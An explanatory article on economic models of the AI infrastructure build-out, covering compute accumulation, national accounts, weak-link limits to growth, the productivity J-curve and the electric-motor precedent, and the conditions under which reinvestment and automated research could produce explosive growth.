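# AI infrastructure build-out and the timing of an economic takeoff

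## What build-out, feedback phase and takeoff mean

The AI infrastructure build-out is the rapid construction of data centres, together with the chips, cooling and power supply that AI systems need. Several economic models of AI predict years of very large spending on the build-out while AI adds little to output. In these models, growth speeds up only once AI-produced output pays for more AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, built one of these models, called GATE. Its announcement, *GATE* (2025), reports that investment in computing hardware in the model may pass 10 percent of world output, about fifty times the actual level when the model was announced. Investors in the model spend most of that money before AI creates much value because they expect large returns from later automation.

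The build-out phase is the period in which computing hardware and its supporting infrastructure grow fast but have little effect on total output. In the feedback phase, which follows, the extra output or knowledge from AI makes AI itself grow faster, by enough to speed up the whole economy. Takeoff is a lasting rise in economy-wide growth to well above its historical rate. The central question is what determines how long after the spending boom the takeoff comes. A two-year interval and a twenty-year one would look much alike at first, because both begin with heavy spending and little effect on output.

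### Yearly investment and installed compute

Newspapers usually report what companies spend on AI hardware in a year. That is a flow. The work that AI systems can do depends on a stock, the chips and equipment in place at a given moment, which economists call the compute stock and write K_C. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, connects the two with a law of motion:

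yearly change in K_C = s_C·Y/P_C − d_C·K_C

Here Y is the economy's total output in a year, and s_C is the compute investment share, the fraction of that output spent on new compute. Their product is the year's spending on new compute. P_C is the price of one unit of compute, so dividing the spending by P_C gives the amount of compute bought. The last term is the compute lost each year, where d_C is the fraction of the installed stock that wears out or becomes obsolete.

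Suppose output is 1,000, the compute investment share is 1 percent and a unit of compute costs 1. The economy then buys 10 units a year. If it starts with 20 units and loses 10 percent of them annually, the stock rises to 28 after one year, 35.2 after two and 41.7 after three. Spending stays the same, but the stock's growth rate falls from 40 percent in the first year to 18 percent in the third. It keeps falling as the stock approaches 100 units, the level at which annual purchases only replace annual losses.

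The depreciation rate therefore matters a good deal, and it varies between models. Sytsma sets it at 10 percent a year, twice his rate for ordinary capital. The technical paper on Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), cites estimates of around 30 percent, because chips fail and better ones soon replace them. At 30 percent, the stock in the example would stop growing at about 33 units instead of 100.

Falling prices work in the other direction. Sytsma lets P_C fall by 15 percent a year to a floor of 1 percent of its 2025 value, so until then the same money buys nearly 18 percent more hardware each year. *GATE* gives the example of Nvidia's H100, the leading chip for AI training when the paper appeared. The chip costs about $30,000 and performs about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, or roughly 10^18 a year per dollar. Buyers of thousands of chips pay more per operation because they also need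 power delivery, cooling and fast connections between the machines.

### Spending on data centres and the services they provide

A data centre affects gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the final goods and services that a country produces, in two ways. The first is the demand effect. Measured by spending, GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. A company that pays builders and equipment makers for a data centre raises investment in that quarter, even if nobody switches the machines on. The second is the capacity effect. Once the machines run, they supply computing services that can raise what the economy is able to produce. This effect takes longer and depends on somebody finding a use for the services.

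*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, Bank of Italy, 2026) traces both channels through the US national accounts, and its figures for a single server rack show the difference between them. Deploying a rack with 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the land, building and cooling, and that sum is counted once. Cloud companies then quote between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year to rent out an equivalent rack, which costs about $0.2 million a year to run. The rack pays for itself in roughly a year if it is fully rented at list prices, but large customers negotiate their own contracts, whose terms are often private.

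Rental income is also an imperfect sign that AI has made anyone more productive, because what it adds to GDP depends on who rents. A household that subscribes to a chatbot adds to consumption, and a foreign firm that uses an American data centre adds to exports. When an AI developer rents the rack to train its next model, the accounts record the rent as research and development, which is a form of investment, so the use of hardware from one round of the build-out is counted as investment in the next. A carmaker that rents the rack to run a production line buys an intermediate input, which adds nothing to GDP directly. GDP rises only if the carmaker then creates more value than before.

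The demand effect is smaller when parts of the rack are imported. About two-thirds of the rack's cost, or $3 million, is the server equipment itself, and foreign plants make and assemble much of this equipment. If all of it comes from abroad, American investment rises by $4.5 million, imports rise by $3 million, and GDP rises by the difference, $1.5 million. Subtracting imports only cancels the amount already counted in investment, so buying foreign chips does not reduce what the country produces. The St. Louis Fed's *How Do Imports Affect GDP?* (2018) gives the example of a $30,000 imported car, which adds $30,000 to consumption and $30,000 to imports, for a net effect of zero. *Net Exports of Goods and Services* (2022), a chapter of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) handbook, explains that statisticians subtract imports separately because the data on consumption and investment mostly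 do not distinguish domestic goods from foreign ones.

A server's production counts toward the GDP of the country that made it, but the capacity effect is the same wherever it was made, because an imported server adds as much to K_C as a domestic one. A country can therefore build up its compute stock quickly while its measured GDP gains little from the purchases. Carpinelli and colleagues find that subtracting imports considerably reduces the contribution of technology investment to American growth in 2025.

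### From compute to output

To describe the capacity effect, growth economists use a production function, an equation that gives the output an economy can produce from its inputs. A common form, and the one Sytsma starts from, is

Y = K^a·(A·L)^(1−a)

K is ordinary capital such as buildings, vehicles and machinery. L is labour. The exponent a is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, historically about one third. A is the level of technology, which includes anything that lets the same workers and machines produce more, such as better methods, designs and organisation. Doubling both K and L doubles output, but doubling only K raises output by about 26 percent, because there are then fewer workers per machine.

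Economists call productivity of this general kind total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantity of inputs cannot account for. Models place it differently, which matters when one compares their numbers. In the equation above A multiplies labour alone, so a 10 percent rise in A lifts output by about 6.6 percent at first, and by the full 10 percent only after ordinary capital has grown to match. In *GATE* the term stands in front of the whole expression, and a 10 percent rise would add 10 percent at once. (*GATE* in fact holds it constant, so that growth from other technologies does not blur the effect of AI.)

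The compute stock does not appear in the equation. Compute can raise output only by changing A or L, and Sytsma builds two scenarios around these routes. In the first, which he calls Tool World, AI helps human researchers find ideas faster and so raises A. In the second, Agent World, AI systems also do whole jobs, and labour becomes

L = L_H + ω·χ·K_C

where L_H is the number of human workers, χ the number of AI workers that one unit of compute can run, and ω the productivity of an AI worker relative to a person. If χ is tiny, an enormous compute stock still amounts to a small addition to the workforce.

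Counting chips also leaves out software. A better training method can get more out of the same hardware, and *GATE* cites studies in which the computation needed to reach a given test accuracy halves every 9 to 16 months. Effective compute is the compute stock multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Better software raises the output of the whole stock at once, while better chips add only to new purchases. Suppose an economy has 100 units of compute and buys 20 more each year. If software becomes twice as efficient, the existing 100 units immediately do the work of 200. If chips become twice as good for the money, the year's purchase is worth 40 units instead of 20, and the existing 100 are unchanged. Effective compute can therefore grow fast even after chip purchases have levelled off.

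### A better model, a spending boom and a takeoff

Public discussion often conflates three events that are measured differently and can happen years apart. A jump in AI capability means a new system can do things its predecessors could not, and researchers measure it with tests. A boom in AI spending is a rise in s_C. A takeoff is a rise in the growth rate of Y, which is visible only in economy-wide output.

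Any of the three may come without the others. A software advance could sharply raise capability on chips that companies already own, without a boom in spending. Expectations alone can sustain a boom for years, as they do in Epoch AI's model. Capability can also advance without a takeoff. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, converts assumed paths of AI capability into paths for GDP up to 2030. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI automates a growing share of cognitive work but adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. An economy that grows at 2.5 percent instead of 2 becomes noticeably richer over a generation, but it has not taken off. The economic effects of electricity and the internet also took time to play out, as Sytsma (2025) notes in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's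 Impact on Productivity Growth*.

The growth rate that counts as a takeoff is partly a matter of convention. Epoch AI uses a recent historical average of about 3 percent a year for the world, and in its model growth during automation is 2 to 20 times that rate, or roughly 6 to 60 percent a year. Epoch AI warns in its documentation that these results depend on the chosen assumptions and are not its own forecasts, and that the model's qualitative patterns deserve more trust than its numbers.

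### Higher output, faster growth and explosive growth

"AI will transform the economy" can mean that output rises to a higher level and then grows at its old rate, that output grows at a higher steady rate, or that the growth rate keeps rising. Economists call the last case explosive growth. The table shows an invented example of each, alongside an economy that keeps growing at 2 percent a year.

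| Output in year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change: 2 percent a year | 100 | 102.0 | 104.0 | 106.1 | 108.2 | 110.4 |
| Higher level: one extra gain of 10 percent, then 2 percent a year | 100 | 112.2 | 114.4 | 116.7 | 119.1 | 121.4 |
| Higher steady growth: 10 percent a year | 100 | 110.0 | 121.0 | 133.1 | 146.4 | 161.1 |
| Explosive growth: 2, 4, 8, 16, then 32 percent | 100 | 102.0 | 106.1 | 114.6 | 132.9 | 175.4 |

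A tool that made every worker more productive once and then never improved would produce the second row. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) gives a mechanism for the other two rows. Today machines need workers, and the shortage of workers limits output. If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, that limit would disappear. As long as each machine built the same number of new ones per year, output would settle into steady exponential growth, probably much faster than today's. If technical progress also raised the number each machine could build, the growth rate itself would rise each year.

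The most extreme version is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. If it rises in proportion and output first takes 20 years to double, the next doubling takes 10 years, then 5, then 2.5. These intervals add up to 40 years, and the formula gives no finite value for output after that date. A real economy would run into some limit first. Trammell and Korinek show how a fixed resource such as land can turn explosive growth back into steady growth. The steady rate may still be very high. In their calculation, full automation raises it by more than a factor of ten when land earns 5 percent of income.

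The early years of the table show why a takeoff is hard to date as it happens. In year 2 the explosive economy is at 106.1, well behind the single-gain economy and barely ahead of the unchanged one. It overtakes the 10 percent economy only in year 5. The single-gain economy grows by 12 percent in year 1, which would look like a takeoff in that year's statistics, but its growth then returns to 2 percent and stays there.

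## Why early infrastructure adds little to output

Output can stay almost unchanged for five years even if the amount of work that AI systems do doubles every year. We can see why by adding AI workers to the human workers in the production function above.

### AI labour that doubles every year

Suppose that AI systems start by doing 0.1 percent as much work as all human workers together. AI work replaces human work perfectly, so an hour of one is worth an hour of the other, and the amount of AI work doubles every year. The number of human workers, the stock of ordinary capital and the level of technology stay fixed. Labour's exponent is 0.65. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report the same figure for labour's average share of income in American private business between 1950 and 2023. After t years, output relative to its starting level is

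Y_t / Y_0 = ((1 + 0.001·2^t) / 1.001)^0.65

| Year | AI labour as % of human labour | AI share of all labour (%) | Output | Growth in the year (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100.0 | |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 100.5 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 102.0 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 12.8 | 11.3 | 108.1 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 115.9 | 7.2 |
| 9 | 51.2 | 33.9 | 130.7 | 12.8 |
| 10 | 102.4 | 50.6 | 158.0 | 20.9 |

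AI labour grows 32-fold in the first five years, but total labour, human and AI combined, grows by only 3 percent and output by 2 percent. AI labour grows 32-fold again in the next five years, which nearly doubles total labour and leaves output 58 percent above its starting level. Compute grows no faster in year 10 than in year 1. Output growth speeds up only because AI's share of total labour has risen from a thousandth to a half, so each doubling of AI labour adds more to the total.

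If takeoff means growth above 6 percent a year, twice the world's recent average, it begins in year 8. In year 5, AI adds 1 percentage point to growth, and it is easy to mistake that year for an ordinary good one.

The date of a takeoff depends on how much AI labour exists today and how quickly it doubles. AI labour needs about ten doublings to match human labour. If each doubling took two years, output would be 2 percent higher after ten years and 58 percent higher after twenty. If AI labour started ten times smaller, these gains would arrive about 6.6 years later. Small errors in measuring today's AI labour therefore matter less than errors in the doubling time, which change the length of every doubling.

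The example holds ordinary capital fixed, but capital would probably grow too. If it kept pace with labour, output in year 10 would be about twice its starting level. The example also assumes that someone pays for the doublings. If the doublings continue, growth in the example levels off at 57 percent a year once AI does nearly all the work, because total labour then doubles each year and 2^0.65 is about 1.57. That is a takeoff, but it is not explosive in the sense defined earlier, because growth stops rising.

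### An input's income share sets its effect on growth

The same result follows from a general rule in growth accounting, the method economists use to divide output growth among its sources. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, state it for capital and labour:

growth of Y = (capital's income share × growth of capital) + (labour's income share × growth of labour) + growth of total factor productivity

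An equation for output can include a separate term for any input. In competitive markets, each unit of an input earns what the last unit adds to output. The input's share of income therefore measures the percentage by which output rises when the input grows by 1 percent.

In the doubling example, AI's share of income is 0.65 times its share of labour. After five years, its income share is 2 percent. AI labour then grows by 100 percent in the following year, so the rule correctly predicts that it adds 2 percentage points to growth that year. After nine years, the income share is 22 percent. The rule predicts growth of 22 percent, slightly above the true 20.9 percent, because it is exact only for small changes.

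The share in this rule is the share of income that compute earns in production. It can be far smaller than the compute investment share s_C while investors are still buying hardware for later use.

An input's share of income can stay small for decades, as it has for ordinary computers. According to Jones and Tonetti, computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to about 3 percent. At a 3 percent share, a stock of computers growing by 30 percent a year would add only 0.9 percentage points to annual output growth.

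This history also casts doubt on the assumption of perfect substitution. In the example, AI's income share rises as its quantity rises. The quantity of computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet its income share has fallen because its price fell faster than its use grew.

### Weak links

One would expect a falling share if computers do some tasks, people do others, and production needs both. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. When it is below one, the scarce input holds output back. Jones and Tonetti call the scarce tasks weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly, while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

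Jones and Tonetti combine tasks with the formula

Y = (average of y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where y_i is the amount done of task i and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.5, the inner exponent is −1, and the formula becomes

1/Y = average of 1/y_i

In an economy with 100 equally important tasks and one worker on each, every y_i is 1, so Y is 1. Machines then take over 20 of the tasks and do them in unlimited quantity at no cost, so 1/y_i falls to zero for those tasks. If the 20 displaced workers stay idle, the other 80 tasks continue as before, the average of 1/y_i is 0.8, and Y rises to 1/0.8 = 1.25. Output is 25 percent higher, and no improvement in the 20 automated tasks can raise it further.

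If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has 1.25 workers. The average becomes 0.8 × (1/1.25) = 0.64, and Y rises to 1/0.64, or about 1.56. More than half of this 56 percent gain comes from the workers who moved.

Average speed works the same way. If a traveller covers one of five equal stretches of road instantly, the journey time falls by a fifth and the average speed rises by only 25 percent.

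Making a share s of tasks free multiplies output by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)) if displaced workers stay idle and by (1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ)) if they move to the remaining tasks. The gain depends heavily on σ, as the results for s = 20 percent show.

| Elasticity σ | Gain if displaced workers stay idle | Gain if they move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 56% |
| 0.75 | 95% | 144% |

As σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, approaches one, the gain grows without limit. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. The studies they cite estimate the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3 to 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower, because part of the measured elasticity comes from firms automating more tasks when wages rise.

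If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 percent, since software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. Jones and Tonetti also calculate the effect of unlimited free cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. It would raise output by a little under a fifth if σ is 0.3, but would more than triple output if σ is 0.75. An error in σ therefore matters as much as an error in the number of tasks that AI can do. The available estimates of σ are also based on past machines. Trammell and Korinek define transformative AI as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own, so such AI would change the elasticity between capital and labour.

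### When the slow phase never ends in a takeoff

If the elasticity between tasks is below one and people must always do some essential task, extra compute eventually stops raising output. Jones and Tonetti consider a case where people always do 5 percent of tasks and machines become unlimited at the rest. At an elasticity of 0.3, output rises to about 3.6 times its starting level. Growth then falls back to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at the remaining tasks.

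Growth could still be fast on the way to that ceiling. If the economy reached it in 20 years, it would grow by 6.6 percent a year until then and slow down afterward. People living through those years could reasonably mistake the temporary speedup for the start of a takeoff.

Researchers disagree about whether such tasks exist. Jones and Tonetti mention helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class as work that people seem likely to do for decades. Trammell and Korinek reply that if a machine can do a task at some cost, however high, rising wages will eventually make it the cheaper option. On this view, a task stays with people permanently only if no machine can do it at any price or if customers want a human to do it, as in childcare or sport. Even then, the service holds back the whole economy only if it remains essential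 to production, and customers may buy less of it.

Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas that lead to further automation. In one version, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in American private business since 1950. Income per person is then 13 percent above its old trend in 2060, and growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. In this version, the paths for full automation, permanent weak links and an intermediate case are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so economists could not tell from decades of growth data which path the economy was on.

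In the other version, machines across the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post about this work, predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because its author expects automation sooner.

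Past data give some support to the weak-link account. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, with machines still improving at those tasks, American private business would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023. Capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing instead of rising to 42 percent. By this estimate, better machines mattered mainly because firms used them for more tasks. By the same logic, a data centre's share of income can keep growing only if AI takes over more tasks.

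The weakest part of this evidence is the count of automated tasks, which Jones and Tonetti obtained by asking ChatGPT. When they halve the rate of automation based on its answers, the estimated lead of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

### Training and depreciation

The analysis so far assumes that all compute serves customers. In practice, AI developers use part of the compute stock to train new models. If they always devote half of the stock to training, AI labour is half as large at every date. In the doubling example, this delays the growth of AI labour and its effect on output by exactly one year.

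A rising training share lengthens the delay. Suppose the compute stock doubles in a year while the share used for training rises from a half to three quarters. The amount of compute left to run finished models would not change, so with the same models, AI labour would not grow that year. Developers accept the delay because a better model lets every chip do more afterwards.

Hardware depreciates faster than long-lived assets such as buildings, so it loses more of its value if it sits unused. After five years, only 17 percent of an initial stock is left at the 30 percent annual rate that *GATE* cites, compared with 59 percent at the 10 percent rate in Sytsma's simulation. If firms need five years to learn how to use AI well, most of the chips bought at the start will be gone by then at the higher rate.

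Much of the spending also goes to replacement. If the stock depreciates by 30 percent a year, buyers must add 50 units for every 100 installed to make it grow by 20 percent, and 30 of those 50 only offset depreciation.

### Reorganisation and the productivity J-curve

Firms have to change how they work before they can benefit much from a general purpose technology, meaning one that spreads through many industries, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to use machine-learning predictions. It builds online ordering, changes whom it hires and teaches customers to order online. The people who do this could have produced goods for sale instead, so the work lowers measured output per worker even though the company now owns something valuable.

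Accountants record little of that value. Sytsma compares a company that spends $100 million on a factory with one that spends the same sum on an AI model, new business processes and staff training. The factory counts as investment, while much of the other company's spending counts as an operating cost.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve. While firms build these hidden assets, official statistics understate productivity growth because they miss part of what firms produce. Later the assets help to produce ordinary goods, and the statistics overstate productivity growth because they miss part of what firms use. For one type of equipment, the error is

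true growth − measured growth = (m − 1) × i × (g_I − g_K)

Here m is the market value created by each dollar of measured investment, i is that investment's share of output, g_I is the growth rate of the investment and g_K is the growth rate of the capital stock. Suppose each dollar of equipment comes with nine dollars of hidden assets, so m is 10. If investment in the equipment is 1 percent of output and grows 10 percentage points faster than the capital stock, official statistics understate productivity growth by 0.9 percentage points. They overstate it when investment later grows more slowly than capital, and the error disappears when the two grow at the same rate.

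Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for this pattern in American data up to 2017. Research and development creates large hidden assets, but investment in it has grown so steadily that the error is negligible. Software had the largest effect, and the gap it created between corrected and official productivity opened in the 1990s and was still widening. In the journal version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) corrected for software and computer hardware together and estimated that the level of productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent above the official figure.

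The size of the correction depends on m. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no firm-level data to estimate m for software and hardware, so they used earlier research that compared companies' computer equipment with their stock market value. The method assumes that investors price companies correctly, so in a stock market bubble it would count investors' optimism as hidden assets.

A J-curve also cannot explain every period of weak productivity. In their 2018 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether hidden assets accounted for the American slowdown after 2004. Correcting for these assets raised the estimated slowdown from 1.23 to 1.68 percentage points a year, because hidden investment had also been large before 2004. They found that the effects of AI itself were "small but growing". Weak measured productivity during a build-out is therefore equally compatible with a later gain and with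 a technology that disappoints.

### Electric motors in factories

The best-known precedent for a long delay is the electric motor. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow said that you could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David pointed out that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of electricity. In 1899 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery.

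*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories moved from steam and water power to electric motors. A steam engine or water wheel turned long steel shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. The whole system ran all day, no matter how many machines were in use. Factories probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883, but early motors only replaced the steam engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in the 1890s, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. Later, manufacturers gave each group of machines its own motor, and eventually each machine.

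Once every machine had its own motor, factories no longer needed drive shafts. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) explains that manufacturers could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work and alter one department without stopping the others. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s, roughly 40 years after the first motors.

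Scarce labour also contributed to the surge. Mass immigration from Europe ended after 1914, and by the 1920s real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Employers responded by choosing workers more carefully and keeping them longer. David and Wright attribute the surge to the new wage conditions and electrification together. They find that output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that electrified most, which suggests that motors did contribute. But because both causes acted at once, the episode gives no reliable estimate of how long a new technology alone takes to raise productivity.

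One objection is that software spreads faster than motors did. David and Wright attribute the slow adoption of motors before the 1920s largely to old plants that were still worth using. Factories also had to wait for cheap power from regional utilities. A firm that subscribes to an AI service can use the computers and internet connection it already has, without scrapping a building or waiting for a power line.

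This objection is convincing about access but less so about reorganisation. Software was already easy to copy in the 1990s, yet it is the asset for which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the gap still widening some twenty years later. Much of the remaining delay depends on what AI can do. If an AI system can take over a whole job, as in Sytsma's Agent World, it adds to the workforce even in a firm that changes nothing else. If it can do only parts of jobs, the firm has to rearrange the rest of the work around it, much as manufacturers redesigned their factories around the motor.

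## How reinvestment and automated research can accelerate growth

In the economic loop, AI systems that do whole jobs generate income, which their owners can spend on compute to run more AI systems, and these produce more output. In the technological loop, AI improves software, chips and other technology, which makes later AI research more productive. The economic loop alone can make growth fast, but for growth to keep speeding up, each dollar spent on compute must also buy more and more work.

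### Spending AI output on more compute

Take Sytsma's Agent World and suppose that AI systems already do so much work that human labour is negligible by comparison. Let B be the work that one unit of compute supplies, adjusted for the level of technology, so that B combines A, χ and ω from the earlier equations. Output is then

Y = K^a·(B·K_C)^(1−a)

The economy invests a share s of its output in ordinary capital and a share s_C in compute. If both stocks depreciate at the same rate d, they grow as follows:

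growth of K = s·Y/K − d

growth of K_C = s_C·Y/(P_C·K_C) − d

As long as B, P_C and the two investment shares stay constant, the stocks settle into growing at a common rate g, because a stock that runs ahead of output becomes harder to expand by the same percentage. Setting both growth rates equal to g gives K = s·Y/(g + d) and K_C = s_C·Y/(P_C·(g + d)). When we put these into the production function, Y cancels and leaves

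g + d = s^a·(B·s_C/P_C)^(1−a)

This formula does not include the size of the economy. An economy ten times larger has ten times as much to invest, but it also needs ten times as much new capital to grow by the same percentage. The growth rate therefore stays constant as the economy expands, even if that rate is high.

Suppose that a is 0.35, d is 10 percent, s is 20 percent and s_C is 2 percent. If B/P_C, the amount of AI labour that one unit of output buys, is 10, then B·s_C/P_C is 0.2, the right-hand side is also 0.2, and the economy grows by 10 percent a year indefinitely. The table shows the effect of raising B/P_C.

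| B/P_C | g + d (%) | Growth per year (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 20 | 31 | 21 |
| 40 | 49 | 39 |
| 80 | 77 | 67 |

Doubling B has the same effect as halving P_C. If better software and cheaper chips together doubled B/P_C every two years, growth would rise from 10 to 67 percent in six years and keep rising. While B/P_C is increasing, the two stocks no longer grow at the same rate, but output grows at least as fast as the formula gives. Raising s_C also increases growth, but only until s_C reaches the limit on investment.

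Depreciation determines whether the loop can run. If both stocks lost 30 percent a year, the rate that *GATE* cites for chips, the first row would give growth of −10 percent. AI output would be too small to replace the machines that produced it, and the economy would shrink until human labour mattered again. With these numbers, B/P_C must exceed about 19 for reinvestment alone to sustain growth. An economy can therefore spend heavily on compute for years and start to grow from reinvestment only after better software or chips raise B/P_C above that level.

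### Automating production without automating research

The formula depends on AI replacing human workers. As long as production needs human workers, investment can add machines but not more of them, so growth in rich countries has relied on technology that makes workers about 2 percent more productive each year. Trammell and Korinek explain that once machines can do the workers' jobs, investment also relieves the shortage of labour.

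People might respond to high growth by saving less, which would weaken the reinvestment loop. Trammell and Korinek find that if machines keep getting more productive and savers weigh present against future consumption in the way economists usually assume, the saving rate cannot fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating.

Growth can accelerate even if machines do not replace workers in every industry. Suppose machines can build more machines without human help, while consumer goods still require both capital and labour. In the special case where capital's share of income in consumer industries stays constant at one third, a capital stock growing by 21 percent a year would make consumption grow by 7 percent. But if capital substitutes for labour less easily than this case assumes, workers' productivity limits consumption. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it relies heavily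 on one form of the production function. Still, it shows that fast growth in machines and data centres need not bring equally fast growth in consumption.

Trammell and Korinek also work out when firms would begin to build machines that replace workers. If a robot that can do one person's job costs 1/θ, firms start to build it once

K/L > (1/θ)·a/(1−a)

If a is one third, capital per worker must exceed half the price of a robot. An economy with $150,000 of capital per worker would meet this condition when the price fell below $300,000. Ordinary growth, which raises capital per worker, and falling robot prices both bring this point closer.

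### When better technology produces more researchers

Economists often describe research with an equation such as

growth of A = c·A^(−β)·R^λ

where R is research effort and c is a constant. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. λ measures how much progress rises with research effort, and it is usually below one because researchers working side by side duplicate some of each other's work. When people do the research, steady progress needs a growing number of researchers, and A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of R. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about one third for λ/β in the economy as a whole. By that estimate, research effort must grow by 3 percent a year to keep technology growing by 1 percent.

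AI changes this if better technology itself supplies more researchers. For example, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If R rises in proportion to A, the equation becomes

growth of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Growth now accelerates if the return to research, λ/β, is above one. When it is below one, ideas become harder to find faster than the extra researchers can make up for, and progress slows. The table gives invented examples in which β is 0.5 and the first doubling of A takes a year.

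| λ | Return to research, λ/β | Second doubling (months) | Fifth doubling (months) | Time until A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 13.8 | 20.9 | never |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | never |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 14.9 years |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 8.5 | 3.0 | 3.4 years |

A return of 1.2 satisfies the condition for explosive growth, but the speedup would be hard to notice in the first few years. A return just above one therefore establishes that growth accelerates, but not how soon.

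With a return of one third, automating research alone would not lead to explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek calculate that it would raise long-run growth from one third to one half of the rate of population growth. It could still cause a large temporary burst of growth. They estimate that if AI software became as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, about as many as there are human researchers today. The capacity of these chips had doubled roughly every ten months over six years. Even if the build-out adds little to output while it happens, it would determine how many AI researchers are available once the software is good enough.

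The return may also be different for AI, partly because the average ability of human researchers has probably fallen as more people have gone into research, whereas a developer can run many copies of its best model. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about three fifths for λ/β after removing this effect. Large AI systems may also share information better than separate human brains can. But some research requires experiments that must be done in sequence, and some depends on data that only real economic activity generates. In either case, more AI researchers would eventually add little.

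### The condition for explosive growth with both loops

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the two loops together. In the model, progress in one research sector raises productivity in others, and higher output finances more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

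*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) restates the condition as a table with one row and one column for each stock that can accumulate. Each entry gives the percentage by which the yearly addition to the row's stock rises when the column's stock is 1 percent larger. A simple case has two stocks, technology (A) and capital (K). Output is A·K^a, the population is constant, and research uses capital in place of people.

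| | Technology 1% larger | Capital 1% larger |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly addition to technology | 1 − β | λ |
| Yearly addition to capital | 1 | a |

Growth is explosive if the table's dominant eigenvalue is above one. This means that if the stocks rise in the right proportions, every yearly addition rises by a larger percentage than the stock it adds to. For this table, the condition works out as

(λ/β)/(1−a) > 1

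Trammell and Korinek derive the same inequality more directly. The factor 1/(1−a) comes from the economic loop, in which better technology raises output, part of the extra output becomes capital, and that capital raises output again. If a is one third, doubling A eventually multiplies the capital stock by 2.8. The next table gives the left-hand side of the condition for the two estimates of λ/β above.

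| Return to research, λ/β | a = 1/3 | a = 1/2 | a = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 3/5 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.80 |

At today's a of about one third, neither estimate reaches the threshold. But if machines took over more of production and raised a to one half, the higher estimate would pass it. Automating ordinary work can therefore make up for weak returns to research. If machines could do all production work, growth would be explosive however quickly ideas became harder to find, unless some other input, such as land, ran short.

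Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation of their own, larger model, calibrated to trends in AI progress. They fully automate software research and set automation in the other sectors at only 5 percent. Within six years, the simulation reaches a singularity, the point at which the equations stop giving finite values. The six years do not start today, because the simulation assumes that software research is already fully automated. The result also depends on the economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. If the extra income went into consumption, or if suppliers could not turn it into more chips, the explosion would have to rely more on the technological loop.

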